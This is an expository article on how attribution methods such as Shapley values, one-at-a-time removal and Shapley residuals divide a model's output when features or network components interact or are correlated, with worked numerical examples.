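# Additivity of feature and component attributions when model inputs interact

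## Contributions, totals and interactions

An attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by splitting it into shares. For example, it divides a loan applicant's score from a bank's model among the applicant's income, credit history and existing debts. The same technique can assign shares to a network's internal parts instead of its input features. Developers use these shares to debug models and check them for unfair treatment, and researchers use them to find out what each part of a network does.

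For some models, the contributions of individual features add up to the output however they are measured. This is not true of most neural networks, because the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of the others. Part of the output then belongs to no single feature, and every attribution method needs a rule for handling it.

### Model, baseline and total

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x with n features, x1 to xn, and returns one number. A classifier returns one number per class, so anyone explaining it must first choose one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the raw score of a chosen class, before it is converted into a probability. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) uses the probability of the predicted class.

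Most methods then divide a total, which is the model's output at the input minus its output at a baseline, f(x) − f(x′). The baseline x′ is a reference input, such as all zeros, the average input, a black or blurred image, or a draw from the training data. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, follow the usual interpretation and treat a feature at its baseline value as absent. They concede that some models may have no input that represents absence, and that baseline methods may suit such models badly.

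The baseline can also be a distribution of inputs. The total is then f(x) minus the average output over that distribution, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out. This generally differs from subtracting the output at the average input. For f = x1·x2 and two equally likely baseline inputs, (0, 0) and (2, 2), the average output is 2, while the output at the average input (1, 1) is 1.

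An attribution is the number a method assigns to a feature as its share of the output. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the total. The residual is the total minus the sum of the attributions, so a complete method has a residual of zero. For a linear model f = β1·x1 + … + βn·xn, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that the natural share of feature i is βi·(xi − x′i), its weight times its change from the baseline. These shares sum to the total.

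Completeness has several other names. Game theorists call it efficiency. It is called local accuracy in work on SHAP, a widely used attribution method from 2017, and summation-to-delta for DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference through a network. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network one layer at a time, the term is conservation, and the equation is different: LRP scores sum to f(x), with no baseline output subtracted. The two totals are equal only when the baseline output is zero. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless group LRP with the methods that divide up the difference between the output and the baseline output, while Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that LRP does not aim for completeness. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) gives a two-part definition that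 covers both cases: the scores must sum to the output for methods without a reference input, and to the difference for methods with one.

One reason to prefer the difference is a proof in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) that no method can both be sensitive and have shares that sum to f(x) alone. A sensitive method gives a share of zero to any feature that never changes the output. If f returns 5 for every input, for example, every share must be zero, so the shares cannot sum to 5. With a baseline, the required total is 5 − 5 = 0, which matches the sum of the shares.

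### Three meanings of "additive"

The word "additive" does three different jobs in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

It can describe the model. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, work with the generalized additive model of Hastie and Tibshirani (1990), which is a constant plus one function per feature:

f(x) = c + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

The individual functions can have any shape, so x1² + sin x2 is additive even though it is nonlinear. The product x1·x2 is not additive. In an additive model, each feature contributes fi(xi) − fi(x′i) regardless of the other features' values, and these contributions sum to the total.

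Additivity can describe the explanation. An "additive feature attribution" is a constant plus a list of shares that together sum to the model's output, so in this sense additivity is completeness. The explanation has this form whether or not the model is additive, so it is not evidence that the model is. Mistaking it for such evidence leads to much misplaced confidence.

Finally, additivity is the name of an axiom that Lloyd Shapley used in 1953 to work out how the players of a cooperative game should share what they earn together. A game here is a rule v that gives every group of players a value. For two games v and u with the same players, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* writes the axiom as φ(v + u) = φ(v) + φ(u), which means that a player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. When applied to models, the axiom concerns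 ensembles. If a bank averages the scores of two models, the attributions for the average must be the average of the two sets of attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) recommends the property for this use. The axiom does not restrict how the features behave inside either model.

### Interaction and correlation

Two features interact in a model if the output's response to one depends on the value of the other. Butler and colleagues give the example 3·x1·x2, where raising x1 by one unit adds 3·x2 to the output. They stress that interaction is a property of the function and is unrelated to correlation between the inputs. The product has an interaction even if x1 and x2 are independent in the data, while x1 + 3·x2 has none even if they rise and fall together in every record.

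Not everyone uses "interaction" this way. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) criticises methods that leave out one feature at a time because they do not account for "feature interactions", and its example is a pair of perfectly correlated features. Removing either one and retraining the model hardly lowers accuracy, so both look worthless. That is a real failure, but it comes from overlap in the data and would arise even if the trained model were a plain weighted sum. Correlation can still affect attributions for a fixed model, but only through the rule for filling in absent features.

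### The value function and its interaction terms

That rule is the value function v. For any subset S of the features, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The simplest version gives the features in S their values from x and all others their values from the baseline. Other versions average over possible values of the absent features, either ignoring the values of the present ones (interventional) or taking them into account (conditional). In every version, v(N) is f(x), where N is the full set of features. With a single baseline, v(∅), the value for the empty set, is f(x′), and the total is v(N) − v(∅).

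Once v is in place, one can separate what a group of features does together from what its members do alone. For two features the calculation is short:

I({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅)

I({2}) = v({2}) − v(∅)

I({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The last line starts from the output with both features present and takes away the output with each one alone. This removes the baseline output once too often, so v(∅) goes back in. The result, the interaction term, is the part of the joint effect that neither feature explains on its own. For a larger subset one continues in the same way, alternately subtracting and adding back the smaller subsets, a procedure known as inclusion-exclusion:

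I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where |S| is the number of features in S. The same thing in words: take the change in output that the whole group produces from the baseline, and subtract the terms of all its smaller subgroups. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate it with the function a + b·x1² + c·sin x2 + d·x1·x2² and a baseline of zero. Keeping x2 at zero and varying x1 isolates b·x1². The reverse isolates c·sin x2. With both features free and those pieces subtracted, d·x1·x2² remains.

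Running the procedure backwards gives the identity on which all later accounting rests:

v(N) − v(∅) = Σ over non-empty S of I(S)

The total equals the sum of the interaction terms over all non-empty subsets of features, including single features. This holds for every model, smooth or not, because each subset's term is defined as the subset's total effect minus the terms for all smaller subsets within it.

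Mathematicians call the procedure the Möbius transform. Game theorists call the terms Harsanyi dividends, and Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, call them interaction pots. In their example, a loan applicant has no checking account and a poor credit history, and part of the rise in the score appears only when both change. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives an example from image models, in which several patches together form the pattern of a head and so contribute to the output as a group.

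Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the inclusion-exclusion terms are the only ones that meet four conditions. The terms must sum to the total. A group must have no term if it contains a feature that does not affect the model's output. If a function has no term for a group, adding that function to the model must not change the model's term for that group. And a group must have no term if its features cannot change the output while all others are at the baseline. The result assumes that the baseline has already been chosen, but that choice matters a great deal, as the example below shows.

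Computing every term takes 2^n model runs for n features, because the model has to be run on every subset of them. *Learning to Understand* (2024) applies the transform to the six-word movie review "Her acting never fails to impress", which has 64 subsets of words. With 20 features, there are already more than a million subsets. The paper's algorithm needs only on the order of K·n runs when at most K terms matter, even if nobody knows in advance which ones. This is far fewer than 2^n if K is small.

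Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, use a function small enough to work through by hand:

f = x1 + 2·x2·x3

The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), so the total is 3 − 0 = 3. (Kumar and colleagues average over independent features with mean zero, which gives the same eight values. The "Shapley residuals" of their title are vectors that measure a game's distance from additivity, a different thing from the residual here.)

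| Features present | v(S) | Interaction term I(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x3 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 3 | 0 |

Two terms differ from zero: 1 for x1 alone and 2 for the pair x2, x3. They sum to 3.

If the baseline moves to (0, 1, 0), the output there is still 0, so the total is still 3. But x2 already has its final value, so changing x3 alone adds the full 2. The terms become 1 for x1 and 2 for x3, with no interaction term, although the model has not changed. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with x1·x2, where all the credit goes to x2 if the baseline is (1, 0). An interaction term therefore describes a function between two points, and the same function can have a large interaction term from one baseline and none from another.

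### One feature at a time

Few people compute all 2^n values. The obvious shortcut is to change one feature at a time, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives formulas for two ways to do this. The first is to add feature i alone to the baseline and record v({i}) − v(∅), which Oh calls the standalone effect. The second is to remove feature i alone from the full input and record v(N) − v(N without i), which Oh calls the in-context effect. Covering one patch of an image and measuring how far the classifier's score drops is an example of the second.

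In the example they disagree about x2 and x3, and neither set sums to the total:

| | Added alone | Removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x3 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |
| Residual | +2 | −2 |

Adding x2 to the baseline does nothing, because x3 is still zero and so the product stays at zero. Removing x2 from the full input makes the product zero and lowers the output by 2, and so does removing x3. Both sets of measurements are correct, and the mismatch comes from treating them as shares of the total.

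The interaction terms show where the gap comes from. The effect of adding feature i alone is I({i}), its single-feature term and nothing else, so the sum over all features omits every term of two or more features. For removal, v(N) is the sum of all the terms plus v(∅), and v(N without i) is the same sum minus every term that involves i. The difference is therefore the sum of all terms that involve i. When one adds these effects up over the features, a pair's term appears twice, once for each member, and the term of a group S appears |S| times. Hence:

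residual when adding alone = Σ over |S| ≥ 2 of I(S)

residual when removing alone = −Σ over |S| ≥ 2 of (|S| − 1)·I(S)

When features interact only in pairs, the two residuals are equal and opposite, as in the table. Averaging each feature's two effects in that example gives 1, 1 and 1, which sum to the total of 3. Averaging can fail when three features interact. One of Oh's test functions is 10·x1·x2·x3, which has a total of 10 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The effects of adding each feature alone sum to 0 and the effects of removing each feature alone sum to 30, so the averaged effects sum to 15 instead of 10.

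Sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output, uses the same pair of measures. *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* (2020), which applies them to climate-economy models, defines a first-order index that excludes interactions and a total-order index that includes them. Researchers in that field don't expect the total-order indices to sum to the change in output.

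The signs reverse when features substitute for each other. Suppose the output is 1 if x1 or x2 is switched on, and 0 otherwise. With both on and a baseline of both off, the total is 1. Adding either feature alone raises the output by 1, so the sum is 2. Removing either alone changes the output by 0, because the other keeps it at 1, so the sum is 0. The pair's interaction term is −1. Removal effects alone would suggest that neither input matters, even though the output depends only on these two.

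The size of an interaction term does not determine how the features interact. Oh gives an example with two independent features, each "high" half of the time. For an OR rule at an input where both are high, v is 0.75 with neither feature, 1 with x1, 1 with x2 and 1 with both, so the pair's term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. For an AND rule at an input where x1 is high and x2 is low, the corresponding values are 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the term is again 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. In both cases, the effect of x1 is 0.25 when it is added alone and 0 when it is removed alone. The cases differ in the effect of adding x2 alone, which is +0.25 under OR, where either feature being high is enough, and −0.25 under AND, where a low x2 prevents x1 from having an effect.

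Comparing the effect of adding a single feature with the effect of removing it is still a useful test for interaction, and it takes little computation. If f is a function of xi plus a function of everything else, the two effects are equal, and Oh's interaction effect, which is the difference between them, is zero. In a model of medical insurance charges, Oh found that smoking has a large effect on its own and an interaction effect that changes sign at a body-mass index of 30. A single figure for smoking would combine these two effects.

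For the model as a whole, the corresponding condition is that a given feature adds the same amount to every group of features it joins. Kumar and colleagues, following game theory, call this an inessential game. All terms of two or more features are then zero, adding a feature changes the output by the same amount as removing it, and the amounts for all features sum to the total. For x1 + x2 + x3 at (1, 1, 1), each feature's amount is 1.

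A zero residual does not mean that a model has no interactions. Another of Oh's test functions is 3·x1·x2 − 3·x3·x4 + x5. With all five features at 1 and a baseline of zero, the total is 1. Adding each feature alone to the baseline gives contributions of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Removing each alone from the full input gives 3, 3, −3, −3 and 1. Both sets sum to 1, so both residuals are zero even though the model has two strong interactions, which cancel.

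Rescaling the removal effects to sum to the total does not solve the problem. Multiplying 1, 2 and 2 by 3/5 gives 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2, which leaves no residual, but x1 now receives 0.6 even though it interacts with nothing and adds exactly 1 in every context. The rescaled shares also violate Shapley's additivity axiom. If x1 and 2·x2·x3 are explained separately, each of the three features receives a rescaled share of 1, which differs from its share in the combined model. The raw removal effects satisfy the axiom but do not sum to the total.

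### Components in place of features

A component is an internal part of a network whose contribution one can switch off or replace. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, a component may be an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text; an MLP layer, which processes each position separately; or a learned feature, a recurring pattern that researchers extract from the network's activity. The players in the formulas above can be components instead of inputs, because cooperative games are defined for abstract players. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, for instance, extends integrated gradients from input features to internal neurons.

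To use the same accounting, let v(S) be the network's output when the components in S work normally and all the other chosen components take a baseline value, which can be zero, an average over many texts, or the value they had on a different prompt. The total is the output of the intact network minus its output with all the chosen components at baseline. Switching off one head in the intact network measures a removal effect, and restoring one head while all the others are off measures the effect of adding it alone. If the second and third of three heads matter only through a product, as x2 and x3 do above, switching the heads off one at a time will again give removal effects of 1, 2 and 2, which sum to 5, although the total is 3.

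Unlike inputs, components work in sequence, so changing an early head alters what every later component receives. The experimenter must decide whether to let the later components' values change too or hold them fixed. That decision is part of the value function, so different decisions give different totals, terms and residuals for the same network.

### Treatments of the residual

For features and components alike, the 2 that x2 and x3 produce together has to appear somewhere in the explanation, or be missing from it. The options are:

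- Divide it among the shares. An equal split gives 1, 1 and 1, which is complete, and Belahcen and Mussard stress that an equal split is only one of several possible rules.
- Report it as a separate term: 1 for x1, 0 for x2, 0 for x3 and 2 for the pair. The sum is exact, at the price of up to 2^n − 1 entries.
- Merge the features that interact and treat them as one: 1 for x1 and 2 for the group of x2 and x3. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) contains a proof that the removal effects of separate groups sum to the total whenever the model is a sum of one function per group.
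- Leave it as an error and state its size: 1, 0 and 0 with a residual of +2, or 1, 2 and 2 with a residual of −2.

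## How Shapley values divide an interaction

The Shapley value is the best-known rule for dividing a joint effect among features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. One-at-a-time effects, by contrast, measure every feature as if it were added first, or every feature as if it were added last.

### The formula and the proof that it is complete

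With n features there are n! orderings. If P is the set of features that come before feature i in an ordering, then the Shapley value of i is

φi = (1/n!) · Σ over all orderings of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition. For f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the six orderings give:

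| Order of entry | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Every row sums to the total of 3, and this is no accident of the example. If three features enter in the order a, b, c, their changes are

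[v({a}) − v(∅)] + [v({a,b}) − v({a})] + [v({a,b,c}) − v({a,b})] = v({a,b,c}) − v(∅)

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving the last value minus the first. This holds for any number of features and any value function. Since the changes sum to the total in every ordering, their average does too. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, use the same argument to show that averages giving some orderings more weight than others are also complete.

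Many orderings place the same set of features before i, and grouping them shortens the calculation. Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, count them: the features in a set S can precede i in |S|! different orders, and the remaining ones can follow it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. This gives the more common form of the formula,

φi = Σ over S without i of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

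For ten features, each share now takes 512 terms instead of about 3.6 million. That number still doubles with every added feature, and Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, point out that an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 2^(224×224) subsets. They describe random sampling of orderings as one remedy. The individual shares may then be imprecise, but by the telescoping argument they still sum to the total if every sampled ordering runs from the baseline to the full input.

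The formula is the only one that satisfies all four of the Shapley axioms:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the shares sum to the total.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Linearity: the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares for each. Shapley's additivity axiom is the case in which both weights are 1.

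### Each interaction term in equal parts

The Shapley value has a second form, which shows directly what happens to interactions. For any subset S, v(S) equals v(∅) plus the interaction terms of all the non-empty groups inside S. A group's term therefore enters the output at the moment when the last member of the group arrives, and in that ordering the last member receives the whole term. Over all orderings, each member of a group T comes last equally often, in a fraction 1/|T| of them. Hence

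φi = Σ over groups T that contain i of I(T)/|T|

In the running example, x1 gets its own term of 1, and x2 and x3 each get half of the pair's term of 2.

This form also explains why averaging a feature's two one-at-a-time effects works for pairs but can fail for larger groups. The average gives the feature half of each joint term it appears in, which is right for a pair but too much for a group of three. For 10·x1·x2·x3, the averaged effects overshot the total, but the Shapley values are 10/3 each and sum to 10.

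Negative terms are also split equally among the players involved. In Stern and Tettenhorst's "glove game" example, player 1 owns a left-hand glove and players 2 and 3 each own a right-hand one. A pair of gloves sells for 1, and single gloves are worthless. The terms for {1,2} and {1,3} are each 1. But all three players together can sell only one pair, so their joint term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Player 1 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the other two get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. The negative term corrects for counting both players 2 and 3 as useful when they are substitutes.

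### Different models with the same shares

The additive model x1 + x2 + x3 and the model x1 + 2·x2·x3 both output 3 at (1, 1, 1), and both have Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1. Kumar and colleagues use this pair to show what Shapley values leave out. Raising x2 from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the additive model's output but 2 to the other model's. Setting x3 to zero doesn't change x2's effect in the additive model, but it eliminates that effect in the other. Because Shapley values divide the interaction equally between x2 and x3, they omit the information a user needs to predict what would happen if an input changed.

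Their admissions example, which they concede is contrived, shows a more serious loss. A college scores applicants by gender and department:

f = g + d − 2·g·d

Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and the two departments are d = 1 and d = −1. The college admits anyone with a score above zero, which happens only when g and d have opposite signs. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 scores 0 and is therefore out. If gender and department are uncorrelated and average zero, the value function is:

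| Known | v |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| gender | 1 |
| department | 1 |
| both | 0 |

Each feature has a term of 1 on its own, and the pair's term is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Each feature receives half of the pair's term, which cancels its own 1, so both Shapley values are 0 and sum to the total of 0. Yet a man applying to the same department would score 2 and get in, and so would this applicant in the other department. Changing either input could reverse the decision. The null-player axiom guarantees a value of zero for a feature that never matters, but a value of zero doesn't show that a feature is unimportant, and it may matter a great deal.

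The same cancellation occurs in a model trained on real data. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour of the day. For one group of cases, the average prediction was 0.24. Fixing the light level at 320 raised it to 0.40, fixing the hour at 10 gave 0.25, and fixing both gave 0.01. Fixing the light level therefore raises the prediction by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The Shapley value for light is the average of these two effects, −0.04. It is small because the effects have opposite signs, but a reader would take it to mean that light hardly matters here.

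### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose the Shapley residual to measure this loss, building on Stern and Tettenhorst's geometric account of the Shapley value. Each subset of features is a corner of a hypercube, and an edge joins any two subsets that differ by one feature. For three features, this is an ordinary cube with 8 corners and 12 edges. Each corner S has the value v(S).

Each edge then gets a number, the change in v when the extra feature joins. These numbers together form the discrete gradient of the game, written ∇v. For a single feature i, the partial gradient ∇iv keeps the numbers on the edges where i joins and sets all the others to zero.

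If i adds the same amount to every group, ∇iv is the gradient of a game in which any group with i has that amount and any group without i has zero. If i's contribution varies, no game has ∇iv as its gradient. The least-squares approximation is the game vi that is zero at the empty set and minimises the sum of squared differences between ∇vi and ∇iv over all edges. Stern and Tettenhorst prove that the games vi, one for each feature, add up to v at every corner, and that vi(N), the value of vi when all features are present, is the Shapley value of i.

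The Shapley residual is the part that the least-squares match cannot reproduce:

ri = ∇iv − ∇vi

It is a vector with one entry per edge, and it can be large even when the shares sum exactly to the total. In the running example, the closest game for x2 has the value 0 when x2 and x3 are both absent, 1/2 with x2, −1/2 with x3, and 1 with both. The presence of x1 makes no difference. Comparing the two gradients edge by edge gives the leftover:

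| Step | ∇iv for x2 | Gradient of the closest game | Shapley residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 joins, x3 absent | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| x2 joins, x3 present | 2 | 3/2 | +1/2 |
| x3 joins, x2 absent | 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| x3 joins, x2 present | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The entries for x3 are the same with the signs reversed, and those for x1 are all zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that the Shapley residuals of all players are zero exactly when the game is additive. They define the Shapley residual of a set as the sum of its members' vectors, which is zero exactly when the set does not interact with anything outside it. The vectors for x2 and x3 cancel, so these two features interact only with each other. In the admissions example, gender and department both have a Shapley value of 0, but their Shapley residuals have entries of ±1/2.

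Like the interaction terms, Shapley residuals depend on the baseline. In the running example, they all become zero if the baseline is changed to (0, 1, 0). With a conditional value function, correlated features can also produce Shapley residuals, even for a linear model.

Kumar and colleagues used records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census to train and test a random forest of ten trees that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They computed Shapley values and residuals for 1,000 people in the test data. The Shapley values for sex were close to zero for both men and women, though they varied more among women. The Shapley residuals were low for nearly all men, but among women they were low almost only for those married to a civilian spouse who was not absent. Kumar and colleagues conclude that sex and marital status interact in more complex ways in the model's predictions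 for women.

The experiment shows that a near-zero share for sex is poor evidence that the model makes little use of it. The role of marital status is less certain, because a single feature's Shapley residual does not show which other features it interacts with. The link between sex and marital status is inferred from the pattern across individuals. Computing the Shapley residual of the two as a set would have tested whether they interact only with each other, but the experiments cover only single features.

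Kumar and colleagues state two main limits of Shapley residuals. First, the calculation needs v for every subset, which restricts it to about 20 to 30 variables, with vectors of between a million and a billion entries. For language models, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) rejects the exact calculation because it takes too much computation, and uses an approximate index of pairwise interactions. Second, nobody had tested whether the residuals help users make better decisions. Kumar and colleagues intend the residuals as a warning attached to a Shapley value, not as an explanation, and they caution that practitioners may misread them, as practitioners already misread Shapley values.

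### Is equal division justified?

The argument for equal division is based on symmetry. For the interaction 2·x2·x3 by itself, exchanging x2 and x3 doesn't change v, so v provides no reason to favour either feature. The axioms extend this reasoning to every model. Any game is a sum of its interaction terms, so by linearity we can treat each term as a separate game. In the game for a group T, features outside T are null players and get nothing, the members are interchangeable and get equal amounts, and efficiency requires those amounts to sum to I(T). Each member therefore gets I(T)/|T|, so no other rule satisfies all four axioms.

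Il Idrissi and colleagues add that weighting all orderings equally is the maximum-entropy choice, meaning it assumes the least about the order in which features should enter.

This makes equal division the neutral choice and a well-motivated convention, but the shares it assigns are not measured effects. In the table of orderings, x2 changes the output by either 0 or 2. Its share of 1 is the average over orderings, and no test that switches x2 on or off in this model would produce that number.

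Many other rules are also complete, so completeness does not single out the Shapley value. If x2 enters before x3 with probability p, then x2 gets 2·(1 − p), x3 gets 2·p, and the shares of all the features sum to 3 whatever p is. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of complete rules. The Weber set contains every weighted average over orderings, and the Harsanyi set contains every division of the interaction terms in which the members' weights are non-negative and sum to 1. They argue that the usual axioms do little to justify one rule over another when the aim is to explain a model, and that the choice of value function, which the axioms do not govern, matters more.

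*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) describes a weighted alternative that divides each interaction term in proportion to what its inputs contribute alone. In 3·x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1), x1 contributes 3 alone and x2 contributes 1, so the interaction term of 2 splits into 1.5 and 0.5. The totals are then 4.5 and 1.5, compared with Shapley values of 4 and 2. The rule is undefined for the running example because x2 and x3 both contribute 0 alone, which makes the proportions 0/0.

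Belahcen and Mussard object that equal division uses only the endpoints of each feature's change, not how the interaction builds up between them. They instead divide each feature's move from baseline to final value into small steps, treat each step as a player, compute its Shapley value, and add up the values for each feature. For x1·x2² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), one step per feature gives each feature 1/2, and two steps per feature give 5/12 to x1 and 7/12 to x2. As the steps shrink, the shares approach 1/3 and 2/3, which match integrated gradients.

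On a German credit dataset, Belahcen and Mussard's method changed the ranking of the features in 12.3% of cases. On heart-disease data, it gave cholesterol a negative share where equal division gave a positive one, and they call the positive share a sign error. Calling it an error assumes that the values between the two endpoints are the right basis for the division. This argument is weakest for categorical features, which have no values in between, so Belahcen and Mussard interpolate between the outputs at the endpoints instead. If all the features in a group are categorical and each is interpolated this way, the interaction builds up evenly and the split is equal again.

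*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) raises a different objection, to the symmetry axiom. If one feature fully determines another, the two carry the same information, and the axiom divides the credit between them. The paper argues that one may prefer to credit the cause alone. It therefore drops symmetry and keeps the other three axioms, which allows any weighted average over feature orderings. For example, an analyst who knows that age influences education can use only orderings in which age comes before education.

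They tested this on census income data with a neural network, placing age, sex, native country and race before the eight other features. Averaged over the data, sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equal to roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Both sets of values had the same sum. The share for sex changed because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and other features later in the ordering, and a conditional value function credits it for that. How important sex appears therefore depends on how the analyst weights the orderings.

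Entering first can raise or lower a feature's share, depending on the interaction. When either of two switches is enough to turn the output on, the one that enters first gets all the credit. With the product 2·x2·x3 and a baseline of zero, the feature that enters first gets none. An analyst who puts causes first will therefore give a cause no credit when the output requires both it and a later feature, even though it gets full credit when the later feature would have been enough alone.

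*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) found several cases in which asymmetric values give counter-intuitive and arguably incorrect results. It recommends using them with generalized additive models, where they behave well, but these models have no interactions to divide. *cc-Shapley* (2026) identifies another inconsistency when a feature X is related to the outcome only through a mediator M, so that X adds no information about the outcome once M is known. If X causes M and M causes the outcome, X enters first and gets credit for its whole effect. If the outcome causes M and M causes X, M enters first and X gets no credit.

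## What correlated inputs do to the shares

Correlated inputs affect the shares through the rule for filling in absent features. Suppose a loan model uses age and years in employment, the applicant is 22, and the calculation needs the model's output when only age is present. The missing years in employment can come from a random applicant of any age, who may have worked for thirty years, or from a random applicant who is also 22.

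### Two value functions with the same total

The first option is the interventional value function. It fixes the features in S at their values in x and averages over the others as they occur in the whole population:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The second is the conditional value function, which averages only over cases that match x on the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

The names vary. Some papers call the interventional version "marginal" and the conditional one "observational". If the features are independent, the two are identical.

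They also agree when no features are present, where each gives the average output, and when all features are present, where each gives f(x). For any value function, Shapley values sum to the difference between these two outputs, so the total is the same under both, and correlation can only move credit from one feature to another.

A linear model is enough to show how much moves. Take f = x1 + 3·x2 at the input (1, 1), where both features are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation a. The average output is 0, so the total is 4. Knowing that x1 = 1 raises the expected value of x2 from 0 to a, and the reverse is also true. This gives:

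| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 + 3a |
| x2 | 3 | 3 + a |
| both | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction term of the pair | 0 | −4a |
| Shapley value of x1 | 1 | 1 + a |
| Shapley value of x2 | 3 | 3 − a |

Each feature's interventional share is its weight times its deviation from its mean, whatever the correlation between the features. The conditional shares change with the correlation a. They are 1.5 and 2.5 when a is 0.5, and both approach 2 as a approaches 1, because the two features then carry the same information.

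The model is additive, yet the conditional game has an interaction term of −4a. With positive correlation, each feature alone provides part of what the other would add, so the two act as partial substitutes. The effects of adding each feature alone sum to 4 + 4a, and the effects of removing each alone sum to 4 − 4a. Under a conditional value function, neither a gap between such a sum and the total nor a Shapley residual is evidence that the model contains an interaction. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that Shapley residuals capture interactions in the model if the value function is interventional.

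For weights β1 and β2 and any input, the conditional share of x1 is

φ1 = β1·x1 + (a/2)·(β2·x1 − β1·x2)

The second part is the credit that correlation shifts between the features. It is zero when β2·x1 equals β1·x2. For example, with x1 + x2 at (1, 1), both features get 1 whatever the correlation. Unchanged shares therefore do not show that the inputs are independent.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, ran a similar simulation with the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1). When the features were independent, their shares were 1, 2 and 3. When only x2 and x3 are correlated, with correlation ρ, the formula above gives 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. Chen and colleagues also found that estimates from a sample of subsets converged more slowly as the correlation rose.

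Correlation has a similar effect on plots that show how the output varies with one feature. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a chosen value and averages over the others without conditioning on that value. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, note that such plots recover the components of an additive function, while plots based on conditional averages do so only if all the features are independent. For example, suppose the function is x1 + 3·x2 and each feature's expected value given the other is a times the other. Partial dependence gives the lines x1 and 3·x2, while conditional averages give (1 + 3a)·x1 and (3 + a)·x2, which count the shared information twice when added together.

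### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Now let f = x1, with the same inputs. The model doesn't use x2, so the interventional shares are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Under conditioning, however, knowing that x2 = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to a, so x2 gets a if it enters first and 0 if it enters second. Its Shapley value is the average, a/2, which leaves 1 − a/2 for x1.

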